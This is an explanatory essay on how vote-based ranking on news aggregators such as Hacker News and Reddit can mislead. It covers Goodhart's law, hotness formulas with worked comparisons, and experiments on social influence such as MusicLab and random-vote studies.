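# Why vote-based and engagement-based ranking can mislead: Goodhart's law on news aggregators

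## What votes on a news site are meant to measure

A news aggregator, such as Digg, Reddit or Hacker News, is a website where users submit links or posts and other users' votes help decide the order in which everyone sees them. Paul Graham launched Hacker News in February 2007 as a side project at the startup investor Y Combinator, which still owns and funds it. Its readers come mostly for programming, technology and science. Reddit is far larger and consists of many separate communities, called subreddits, each with its own ranking. Both sites rank stories by a score computed from their votes and age. The people who run these sites want a page worth reading, and they use votes to estimate what belongs on it because votes can be counted.

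In January 2019 the programmer James Fisher published a blog post titled "My parents are Flat-Earthers", and someone submitted it to Hacker News. Fisher described what happened to it there in *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019). A submission starts on the page of new posts, a chronological list that few readers visit. Readers can upvote a story but not downvote it, and after a handful of votes it becomes eligible for the main ranking. Sources differ on the exact number. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, observed stories entering with three upvotes in data from 2014, while *Beyond the Front Page* (2025), a personal guide to the site, gives the requirement as four upvotes in addition to the one point every submission starts with. The front page shows the first thirty stories in the main ranking. Fisher's post reached the top and stayed there for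 about an hour before dropping to position 26.

Fisher asked the moderators why the post had fallen so suddenly and learned of three causes. A moderator had penalized it, users had flagged it as a story that did not belong, and software that detects overheated discussions had demoted it. That software reportedly reacts when comments outnumber points, and the post had 211 comments and 173 points. Most stories decline more gently, as their scores fall with age and newer stories overtake them. Even so, Stoddard found that within twelve hours of submission, more than 95% of articles had received over 90% of the votes they would ever get.

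Even so, the post did better than most. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the two weeks Stoddard observed, and only about 1,500 reached the main ranking.

Sites rely on votes largely because somebody has to sort roughly 400 submissions a day. The older solution was to pay editors, as did Slashdot, a technology news site that predates the aggregators. *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (Graham, 2009) described Digg as "Slashdot with voting instead of editors". Votes cost a site almost nothing because readers supply them while using the site. They also arrive within minutes, which matters for news. No employee has to read the submissions, or know enough about compilers or monetary policy to judge them.

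No large aggregator has run entirely without editors. According to the Hacker News FAQ, user flags, anti-abuse software, the weighting of particular accounts and sites, and moderator action all affect rank, as well as points and time. Graham suspected that human editors had in effect chosen many of Digg's top stories too. But votes still influence rank the most, so it matters what they are meant to measure.

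### Three targets behind the word "quality"

A ranking has a target, which is what it is meant to measure or promote, and a proxy, which is the quantity a site can record and sort by. On Hacker News the main proxy is the number of upvotes. Most people would probably say the target is "quality", but that word can mean at least three different things.

One thing votes may be meant to measure is how readers would vote under fair conditions. Stoddard defines an article's quality, here called equal-exposure quality, as the relative number of votes it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of randomly chosen users, without displaying its current score or comment count. This definition accepts the assumption, built into Hacker News and Reddit, that an article with more votes is better, all else equal. The raw count is then flawed only because all else is not equal. For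 example, an article at the top of the page gets more readers, and so more chances at a vote, than one at position 50.

Stoddard acknowledges that the definition has limits. It treats quality as fixed, although a thread that asks readers for suggestions gets better or worse with the replies. It also depends on who is voting. A post that rises to the top of the news subreddit may appear on Reddit's general front page, where a different crowd sees it. Equal-exposure quality therefore always reflects the judgment of a particular population, and doubling a site's readership may change the quality of every article on it, even if the articles stay the same.

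A more demanding target is what readers would endorse on reflection. People vote in the moment, often after a glance, and Graham noticed that this systematically favours links that are easy to judge. A new mathematical theorem takes effort to judge. An amusing cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people upvote it without reading it. Graham's Fluff Principle holds that on a site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody takes specific measures against them. Equal exposure would not prevent this. If the same ten thousand people saw the theorem and the rant, the rant may well get more votes, though many of them might choose the theorem if asked a week later which they were glad to have seen.

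Graham had the same worry about the site as a whole, and wanted to be sure it wasn't wasting the time of thousands of smart people. Readers who share this worry can turn on a Hacker News setting called "noprocrast", which by default lets them in for 20 minutes at a time and then locks them out for three hours. Anyone who turns it on wants, on reflection, to spend less time on the site than their clicks suggest. Vote counts don't capture that preference. To learn it, a site would have to ask readers later, which is slower and takes more work than collecting votes.

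The Hacker News guidelines sum up the site's purpose as "anything that gratifies one's intellectual curiosity", and rule out most stories about politics, crime, sports and celebrities. To make votes a better proxy for that purpose, they also tell users to upvote what they personally find interesting and not to solicit votes. If everyone complied, upvotes would track the stated purpose fairly well.

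Daniel Gackle, the site's long-time moderator, who writes as "dang", does not think upvotes identify the stories the guidelines ask for. In a comment from the mid-2010s, he wrote that such stories "regularly attract fewer upvotes" than stories with some other appeal. Some years later he went further, writing that by upvotes alone the site would be "dominated by indignation and sensationalism". He gave no figures for either claim. As a moderator he has a stake in the view that the site needs moderating, but few people have watched more stories rise and fall.

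Owners choose a site's stated purpose, and they choose differently, so the same front page could succeed on one site and fail on another. If Hacker News were a standalone business, dang said, it would have to optimise for traffic and not for curiosity. According to Graham, Reddit was a startup that set out to grow as fast as possible, and in its early years it censored nothing except spam. It eventually drew far more traffic than Hacker News.

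Fisher's flat-earth post shows how the targets come apart. With 173 points and an hour in first place, it would quite likely have done well under equal exposure too. Measured against the purpose of the site it did badly, at least in the moderators' judgement, and their complaint was mainly about the discussion it provoked: religious flamewars, armchair diagnosis and harsh words about other people's families. As for reflection, Fisher had every reason to want the post back on top and nonetheless concluded that burying it was a good thing. (That is one person's second thoughts, and an author's rather than a voter's.)

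Votes can also outweigh a deliberate correction. In October 2019, a story about the games company Blizzard was the top item of its day despite receiving what dang called the standard downweight for indignation. Conversely, a dense article on an obscure proof may be what the guidelines ask for and still lose on votes, however many people see it, because so few of them can tell whether it is good.

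So the claim that a ranking works is incomplete unless it says what the ranking is meant to achieve. Evidence that popular stories have high equal-exposure quality would count in favor of the ranking on a site that only wants to give readers what they vote for, but it would not address Gackle's complaint.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a proxy may fail because people rely on it is called Goodhart's law, and it comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, measures of how much money is in the economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the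 British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote is a later one, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". "Target" here means the proxy people aim at, rather than what the proxy stands for. Strathern's wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency to collapse. Under Goodhart's wording, a proxy could get somewhat worse under pressure and still be useful, which may be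 true of vote counts.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, so the relationship must have existed first. If readers have always upvoted outrage over curiosity, then upvotes were a poor proxy for curiosity even before any optimisation. Part of Gackle's complaint seems to be of this kind. Graham's 2009 report describes something closer to the state before a collapse. After two years, with traffic up from about 1,600 to 22,000 daily visitors, the front page still held roughly the stories it would have held at the start, though this was not due to votes alone, because editors were already removing fluff.

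Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the collapse can happen. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, so the regulator accepts anything with an M above some threshold c. A front page almost exactly fits this model. M is a story's score, G is whatever target the site has, and c is the score of the story in thirtieth place.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose M = G + X, where X is random error. The stories with the highest scores are usually both good and lucky, so on average they are less good than their scores suggest. For example, of two equally good articles, one reaches the front page because a few keen readers were browsing the new page when it was submitted, and the other disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper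 on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can discount a high score for the luck it probably contains. Both claims can be true, because the discount corrects the estimate on average but does not identify which stories were lucky. Where noise is the only problem and affects all stories alike, sorting by votes is still the best option available.

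*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among stories with between 5 and 50 points, more votes might go with more intellectual interest, while the few stories that reach 1,000 might mostly be scandals. The cause may be a model that was always too simple but looked adequate in the ordinary range, or a real change in what produces the numbers. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate a changed relationship with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant is harder to foresee than plain noise, because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

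*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy without changing the target. A site that doubles the size of its upvote arrow will probably collect more votes, but the articles will be no better. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing pupils' grades. The grades go up, but the pupils have learned nothing more, and the grades become a worse measure of what each pupil knows. A regulator can understand the original relationship between proxy and target perfectly and still destroy it by intervening. Aggregators run this risk constantly, since putting a story on the front page is an intervention that brings it votes.

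*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A company that wants publicity can ask its employees to upvote its product launch, and the score then reflects the size of the company's staff. Some people exploit a measure they know the site will use. In other cases, the site itself creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Hacker News gives its users a reason to post whatever collects upvotes by awarding them "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Voting rings and bots are organised ways to collect upvotes, but people can also pursue them without cheating. According to Graham, writers were already producing articles to draw traffic from aggregators by 2009, sometimes from one specific aggregator.

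The four kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together and, as Manheim and Garrabrant concede, do not map neatly onto the original law. Goodhart's own case looks closest to the adversarial kind, because the people a policy affects change their behaviour in response to it. On a news site, luck on the new page and odd behaviour at extreme scores would distort the ranking even if every voter were honest and no submitter knew the formula.

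## How a hotness score is computed

Aggregators rank stories by a hotness score that combines votes and time, because sorting by votes alone would keep the most popular story in the site's history on top forever, and sorting by time alone would ignore votes. Time decay is the part of the score that lowers a story's standing as it gets older. Miller (2009), in *Rank Hotness With Newton's Law of Cooling*, wrote that hotness has no rigorous definition and took it to mean a lot of recent activity. In practice, each site defines hotness through the formula it picks.

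### Hacker News

Paul Graham wrote Hacker News in Arc, his own programming language, and has published versions of the code. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, a blog post that works through one of them, gives the ranking as an equation:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting 1 from the votes cancels the point every story starts with, so a new story has a score of zero. The exponent 0.8 makes each additional vote count for slightly less than the one before, so doubling the votes raises the score by about 74%. Adding 2 to the age treats every story as two hours old when it appears. Without that, a story with two votes one minute after submission would score about 1,600 and rank above everything else on the site. The exponent 1.8, which Hacker News calls gravity, controls how fast stories sink. The penalties are multipliers below 1 for certain kinds of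 story, such as those with more comments than votes.

Suppose one story has 30 votes after one hour, another has 100 votes after five hours, and no penalties apply. The first scores 29^0.8 / 3^1.8, which is 14.8 / 7.2, or about 2.05. The second scores 99^0.8 / 7^1.8, which is 39.5 / 33.2, or about 1.19. The newer story ranks higher with less than a third of the votes, and the older one would need about 196 votes to match its score.

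The newer story's higher rank depends on the formula's constants, though it may seem fair because that story has collected votes faster. In an earlier release of the code, gravity was 1.4 and the votes had no exponent. With the same votes from the same readers, that version ranks the older story higher, by 6.49 to 6.23.

Because the exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, every story sinks eventually. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* gives the example of a story that gets 100 votes an hour and still falls behind a new one getting 10. With the later constants, this takes a little over 40 hours. A story with a steady flow of votes reaches its highest score in under two hours, and real stories peak even sooner because many of their votes come in the first hour or two.

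The 0.8 exponent on votes has the same effect on the order of stories as a higher gravity, because raising every score to the power 1/0.8 leaves the order unchanged and turns the formula into (votes − 1) / (age + 2)^2.25. Some summaries, including *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015), drop the 0.8 but keep the 1.8, which describes a slower decay than the code produces. With that version, the older story in the example above would need only 134 votes instead of 196.

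There is good evidence that the live site used the published formula in November 2013. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days, computed their scores and compared these with the actual order. Most stories were where the formula put them, and the exceptions were consistently lower, which suggested penalties. Shirriff never saw stories drift out of place as they aged, which would have happened if the real gravity had been different. The evidence is weaker for today because the site's operators can change the constants while the server is running. The Hacker News FAQ confirms only the general form, points divided by a power of time.

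The order on the page also lags behind the scores. To save computing time, the software recalculates a story's score when somebody votes for it. Otherwise, it recalculates the score of one random story from the top 50 every 30 seconds. A story that has stopped getting votes therefore stays in place for 25 minutes on average before it moves down.

### Reddit

Reddit's classic "hot" score adds and subtracts where Hacker News divides:

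score = log10(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

The base-10 logarithm is 1 for 10 net votes, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Since 750 minutes is 12.5 hours, a tenfold lead in votes makes up for being 12.5 hours older. If nobody has downvoted the two stories in the example, the newer one scores 1.40 and the older one 1.60. Reddit's formula therefore ranks the older story first, while Hacker News's ranks the newer one first.

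The code uses a story's submission time rather than its age. It counts the seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the submission, divides by 45,000, and adds the result to the logarithm. This gives the same order, because newer stories start with higher scores instead of older ones losing points. A story's score therefore changes only when somebody votes, so the site can store it and doesn't need random re-ranking.

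Sorting by a logarithm gives the same order as sorting by the number inside it, so Reddit's ranking is exactly what one would get by counting every net vote equally and halving each story's total every 3.8 hours. According to a comment in the modified copy of Reddit's code used by Blender, an animation software project, the logarithm gives the first ten upvotes the same weight as the next hundred. This is roughly true of the score, but it can mislead about the ranking.

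The two sites differ mainly in how a story's rank decays with age. On Reddit, a story four hours older than its rival always needs about 2.1 times as many votes to match it. On Hacker News, a four-hour gap matters less as stories get older. The older story needs 6.7 times as many votes if the two are one and five hours old, but only 1.4 times as many if they are 24 and 28 hours old.

Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers, so the code needs a special rule for posts with at least as many downvotes as upvotes. Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* reported a 2013 dispute over an older version of that rule. A commenter who appeared to be a Reddit administrator replied that posts with negative scores would not show up on the hot page anyway. According to mbillard's *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*,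 Reddit changed the hot formula in January 2014.

All this comes from code that Reddit no longer publishes. Reddit closed its open-source repositories in 2017 and has disclosed almost nothing about its scoring since, as Broderick and Bumas found in *Reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works*. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) could say only that the score behind the site-wide feed r/popular likely draws on recency, comment rate and votes. Other feeds differ from user to user. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit said that its "Best" sort on mobile used machine learning to predict what each person would enjoy, based on their votes, subscriptions, comments and other activity. In October 2026 the company announced that it was splitting its home feed into two tabs, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Reddit is taking a page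 out of TikTok's book*. "Following" shows only communities the user has joined, while "For You" adds personalised recommendations.

The classic formula is therefore a poor guide to what a Reddit user sees today, but other sites still use its form. Lobsters, a small computing site, adds the base-10 logarithm of a story's votes to a time term, so that a tenfold lead in votes offsets 22 hours of age. Raykar read the site's code for *How the Lobsters front page works* (2026) and found that upvotes on comments also count, at half weight and only up to the story's own score. Authors who submit their own work get a bonus of 0.25, which has the same effect, though Raykar calls it tiny, as about 78% more votes or a head start of five and a half hours.

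### Bear's three attempts

Bear is a minimal blogging platform with a discover page that ranks posts by upvotes and age. In *A better ranking algorithm*, its creator, Herman, describes three attempts at a formula. He explains that Bear has much less traffic than Hacker News or Reddit, but that occasionally a post goes viral on one of those sites and brings in a flood of upvotes.

The first attempt adapted the Hacker News formula:

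score = (upvotes − 1) / (age in hours + 4)^1.2

The formula ran for over a year. A few viral posts had several orders of magnitude more upvotes than the rest, and some stayed on the first three pages for up to a year. Under this formula, a post with ten times the votes takes nearly seven times as long to fall to the same score. A post with 10,000 upvotes would outrank a day-old post with 15 until it was about nine months old. Herman could have raised the gravity, but that would also have pushed out decent recent posts with 10 or 20 upvotes.

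For the second attempt Herman took the logarithm of the votes but kept the division:

score = log(upvotes) / (age in hours + 4)^1.1

Now posts dropped off the page too fast, even with lower gravity. Herman concluded that the formula contained two forms of decay. The logarithm compressed the votes so much that 10,000 upvotes counted for only 3.4 times as much as 15, and dividing by a power of age then outweighed the differences that remained. The page had also become slow because the database recalculated every post's score on each visit, which sometimes took a few seconds.

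The third attempt follows Reddit:

score = log10(upvotes) + days from 1 January 2020 to publication / 14

A post now needs ten times as many upvotes to outrank one two weeks younger, so each tenfold increase in votes keeps it ahead for two more weeks instead of multiplying the time it stays ahead, as in the first attempt. The post with 10,000 upvotes outranks the day-old post with 15 until it is about 40 days old, instead of nine months. The logarithm contained viral posts in this third attempt because Herman added the time term instead of dividing by it. Herman credits the logarithm, but the second attempt also had one. The server also does less work because it recalculates a score only when somebody votes.

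(Herman's post misprints Reddit's formula as a division, which would rank the older of two equally popular posts first. It also has 8,600 where *Ranking algorithm for Bear Blog discover page*, quoting the site, has 86,400, the number of seconds in a day.)

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, still uses a formula similar to Bear's second one. Both divide a logarithm of votes by a power of age, and Lemmy sets the gravity to 1.8. According to its documentation, the formula is meant to counterbalance the snowballing of votes while keeping them relevant in the long term.

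The table shows how many upvotes a story needs to match the hotness score of one that is four hours younger and has 30 upvotes. The figures are for stories with no downvotes, bonuses or penalties, and no upvotes on their comments.

| Formula | Stories 1 and 5 hours old | Stories 24 and 28 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, earlier code | 96 | 36 |
| Hacker News, later code | 196 | 41 |
| Reddit, classic "hot" | 63 | 63 |
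| Lobsters | 46 | 46 |
| Bear, first attempt | 60 | 35 |
| Bear, second attempt | 660 | 51 |
| Bear, third attempt | 31 | 31 |
| Lemmy | about 9.5 million | 89 |

All of these formulas reward votes and newness, but they weight the two very differently. Some of the difference makes sense, because Bear was getting fewer than a hundred posts a day when Herman wrote and could keep them up for weeks, while new posts arrive much faster on Hacker News. But site operators seem to set the constants largely by feel. Miller described the choice as a judgment call in a 2009 post. When users complained that Reddit's front page had gone stale, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, agreed that they might be right. "We didn't change anything, but it feels slower," he said in Motherboard's *Reddit admits its front page is broken*.

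### Deriving a formula from how people visit

In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller (2015) tried to work out what the formula should be from an explicit target, the benefit a visitor can expect from being shown a story. A story the visitor hasn't seen is worth +1 if they like it and −1 if they dislike it, and a story they have already seen is worth 0.

Two probabilities are then needed. The first is the chance that the visitor will like the story, which Miller estimates from the votes as (U + 1) / (U + D + 2), where U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. The second is the chance that the story is new to the visitor. Miller assumes that people reload the page at random moments but at a steady average rate, λ. The chance that someone has not loaded the page since a story appeared, t seconds ago, is then e^(−λt). Multiplying the expected payoff of a new story by this chance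 gives

expected benefit = (U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−λt)

Taking the natural logarithm, which leaves the order unchanged, gives ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − λt. Reddit's formula, converted to natural logarithms, is ln(U − D) − t/19,543. The first and last terms match if λ is 1/19,543, which means the average visitor loads the page every 19,543 seconds, or 5.43 hours. Miller did not measure how often people visit Reddit. If the model is right, Reddit's constant implies this interval, whether or not anyone at Reddit intended it.

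Reddit's formula lacks the middle term, which divides by the total number of votes. Without it, a post with 1,000 upvotes and 600 downvotes ranks above a post of the same age with 200 upvotes and no downvotes, because its net score is 400 rather than 200. In Miller's version, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.99 against 0.25 before the discount for age. Leaving the term out would be harmless only if all posts of the same age had the same number of votes.

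Miller was cautious about recommending the change. The model treats every liked story as equally valuable, so it would push an extraordinary story down the ranking as quickly as a mildly pleasant one. Reddit's bias towards heavily voted posts might partly offset this if outstanding stories draw more votes.

Hacker News stories have no downvotes, so the number of people who passed over a story is unknown. Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, estimates it from the story's age t alone. If N people use the site, N(1 − e^(−λt)) of them have loaded the page since the story appeared, and the share who liked it is its upvotes U divided by that number. Multiplying this share by the chance that the story is still new to a visitor, and dropping N, which is the same for every story, gives a score of U / (e^(λt) − 1).

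For a two-hour-old story on a site whose users reload every four hours, Miller calculates that upvotes must grow by 38.5% in the next hour to keep the story's rank value constant. This appears to be a mistake, because growth at that rate only keeps the estimated share of people who like the story constant. The rank value would still fall, since fewer of those people will find the story new. Keeping it constant takes growth of about 64% an hour.

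Age matters in this second model for two reasons. An older story is less likely to be news to a visitor, and more people have had the chance to vote on it, so each vote is weaker evidence that people like it. *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) similarly treats (age + 2)^1.8 in the Hacker News formula as a rough estimate of how many people voted on an item or looked and chose not to. The post tests several formulas on a simulated comment section with 240 visitors a day. A simplified Hacker News formula produced 0.899 upvotes per visitor, compared with 0.848 for sorting by net votes and 0.607 for a random order. Sorting by the true chance of an upvote, which is unknown on a real site, produced 0.978. The simulation covers comments, not stories, and its author doubts how far the results generalise. Still, they suggest that dividing by age can help even where nobody cares about news, because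 age gives some information about exposure, the number of people who saw an item.

### What the formulas leave out

Age is only a rough substitute for exposure, the number of people who saw a story. Two stories might each have 30 votes after an hour, though 300 people saw the first and 3,000 saw the second. One in ten readers voted for the first and one in a hundred for the second, but every formula in the table gives them the same score. Exposure can differ this much just because one story appeared at a busy time of day and the other at night. Herman considered counting a post's views against it, which would bring the score closer to an upvote rate, but worried that this would hurt long posts that people open and save for later.

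The formulas also ignore where on the page people saw a story. Miller's models assume that everyone who loads the page sees every story on it, so equally old stories in first and fiftieth place have the same audience. But readers may never scroll that far. In that case, a vote near the bottom of the page is stronger evidence of a story's appeal than a vote near the top, yet it adds the same amount to the score.

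They also don't consider who voted. The Hacker News code discards upvotes from suspected sockpuppets (extra accounts created to manipulate the voting), but otherwise an expert's vote on a proof counts as much as the vote of someone who read only the title. Herman has considered giving people with good taste ten times the normal vote. Bear's simpler remedy was to remove the upvote button from the feed and leave it only at the bottom of each post, so that readers at least have to open a post before they can vote.

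## How page position and early votes reinforce themselves

A story's position on the page affects how many more votes it gets. Each vote raises its hotness score, which moves it up the page, where more people see it and some vote for it. Few people see a story that starts slowly, so few can vote for it. A handful of votes in the first hour can therefore leave two equally good stories far apart by the end of the day.

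The formulas make the earliest votes worth the most. Under Reddit's classic formula, going from one net vote to two lifts a post as much as being 3.8 hours newer, while going from 100 to 101 is worth about three minutes. Time decay eventually stops the loop, but it also leaves posts that start slowly little time to catch up.

Readers reinforce the loop in two ways. *Position bias* is the tendency of items higher on a page to get more attention and votes whatever their merit, as when someone opens the top story because it is first on the screen. *Social influence* is the effect of seeing other people's choices on a person's own, as when someone opens the same story because it has 900 points. The two are hard to tell apart on an ordinary front page because the top stories usually have high scores too. The difference matters to a site that wants to weaken the loop, because hiding the scores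 would reduce social influence but do little about position bias, while giving each reader a random order would do the opposite.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg asked people to read and rate posts ordered by various algorithms. Random order produced the least biased ratings, but it could show people a lot of posts that didn't interest them. Sorting by previous votes gave inconsistent results, because small early differences led to different final ratings.

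### When an early lead becomes permanent

If a high rank gives a large enough advantage, the loop can reverse differences in quality as well as exaggerate them. In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) studied systems in which an item's growth depends on its current rank. They proved that if higher-ranked items tend to grow faster, the order eventually stops changing. Early chance can determine the final order.

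One of their examples is a page with only two stories. The better story has an appeal of 3 and the worse one an appeal of 2, so with equal exposure they would get 60% and 40% of the votes. The story on top gets a bonus of 2, and both get it if they are tied. Each new vote goes to a story with a probability proportional to its appeal plus its bonus. The better story gets 5/7 of new votes (71%) when it leads, and the worse one gets 4/7 (57%) when it leads, so either story's lead tends to grow. If both start with no votes, the better story ends up permanently ahead three times in four and the worse one once in four.

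With a bonus below 1, which is the difference in appeal, the result changes. The better story then gains votes faster even from second place, and sooner or later it takes the lead for good. So a ranking by votes can correct its own early mistakes among stories of very different appeal while locking them in among stories that are nearly as good as each other. (The model has no time decay. On a real site, the better story may sink off the page before it catches up.)

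The model does not establish how large the bonus is on any actual site, or whether it comes from position bias or social influence, so experiments are needed to find out.

### The MusicLab experiments

Nobody can rerun a day on a real site to see whether the same stories would win again. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, MusicLab, to run several histories in parallel. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited it, mostly from a website for American teenagers and young adults. They could choose from a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

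The site assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, which listed the songs in random order and did not show what anyone else had chosen. It divided the rest among eight "worlds". People in each world could see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but could not see anything from the other worlds. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

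A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as the measure of its quality. This is very close to Stoddard's equal-exposure quality.

The researchers ran this design twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. No song had a better position than another on average, so only the download counts could make the songs' popularity differ between worlds. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, much like a front page.

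In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. Which songs became popular also varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this variation as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance without any influence, because the average song in the grid experiment got only about 17 downloads per world. They therefore split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the difference between the halves. The worlds differed by more than the halves did, and the excess was larger with the sorted list than with the grid.

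The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another, according to *Create zero variable cost data*, a section of Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*. It ranked 26th in quality, according to Watts's essay *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success.

The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Even the best songs' market share varied from world to world, and by more than that of other songs. If news stories behave in the same way, a front page will seldom bury an outstanding story or promote a terrible one, but luck will strongly affect which of the decent ones people see.

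The grid experiment is good evidence that social influence is enough to make success more unequal and less predictable, even when position favours no song. The evidence on position bias is weaker. The sorted list probably caused most of the increase in these effects in the second experiment, but other things changed too. The menu went from three columns to one, and the share of women participants rose from 36% to 74%, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect. No world had songs sorted by popularity with the counts hidden, which would have isolated the effect of position. On a news site, hiding the counts would not fully isolate it, because readers know that the page is sorted by votes and can treat a high position as a sign of what other people liked.

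Real markets may well be less predictable than MusicLab. Its visitors could take part only once, chose from just 48 songs, and were not influenced by critics or advertisements. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment.

The download counts seem to have changed what people tried more than what they liked. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the MusicLab data as two decisions, whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. They found that social influence mattered only for the first. It still had large effects because the median visitor listened to only one song.

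On a news site, the corresponding decisions are whether to open a story and whether to vote for it. If Krumme and colleagues' result carries over, a high score mostly leads readers to open a story, and they then judge it for themselves. The total number of votes would then be distorted, but the share of readers who vote for a story after opening it would still be fairly informative. The result may not carry over, because MusicLab asked people to download a song only after they had started to play it, while Hacker News readers can upvote a story without opening it.

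In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular ones appeared to be the hits, and observed 12,207 new participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a better option can recover from a bad start. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number resist and choose what they think is best. Their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same, and the better option gains ground until it leads. This matches the two-story example with a small bonus. The recovery requires that people can still find the better option, which was easy on a menu of 48 songs and is much harder on a site that shows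 30 stories out of hundreds.

### What one random vote does

MusicLab was an artificial music market. Two later experiments tested the loop on working news sites by adding a single vote at random.

On an ordinary site, a comment with a high score might be very good, or it might have had a few lucky early upvotes that attracted more. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, Sinan Aral, one of the researchers behind the earlier experiment, gave this as the reason for randomising. Over five months, the team manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a Reddit-like news aggregator that they cannot name for legal reasons. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains, each new comment started with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither.

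*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reported that the fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. The fake downvote attracted further downvotes, but it attracted even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the final rating was about the same as without it. The paper attributed the pattern to a mix of changed opinions and higher turnout, on a site where people tended to upvote anyway. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether readers were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

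The site sorted comments by time rather than by score, so a vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of social influence. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) concluded that seeing earlier ratings creates path dependence, meaning the final rating depends on which ratings happened to come first.

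Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do change the order. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. The researchers then subtracted their own vote, so any remaining difference in scores came from other people.

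The experiment covered 93,019 posts. An upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages are a poor guide to the effect on a typical post, because most posts ended with a score of 2 or less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that the upvote left the median score unchanged and that the downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. The gains from an upvote were concentrated among posts that did well. Posts with the extra upvote were 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000, though the second figure is probably imprecise because so few posts score that high. The downvote did not change a post's chance of reaching such scores.

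The researchers expected immediate votes to matter more than late ones, but for posts the delay made little difference. This is consistent with early votes being special, because the typical post gets hardly any votes, and a vote that arrives after an hour may still be one of its first.

A vote on Reddit changes both a post's visible score and its rank, so this experiment cannot separate social influence from position bias. Glenski and Weninger attribute the result mostly to visibility. Reddit discourages downvotes except for posts that are off-topic or otherwise improper, and the vast majority of votes are upvotes, so almost any extra audience raises a post's score. They also mention a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted, but this is weak support because people may not notice what influences them.

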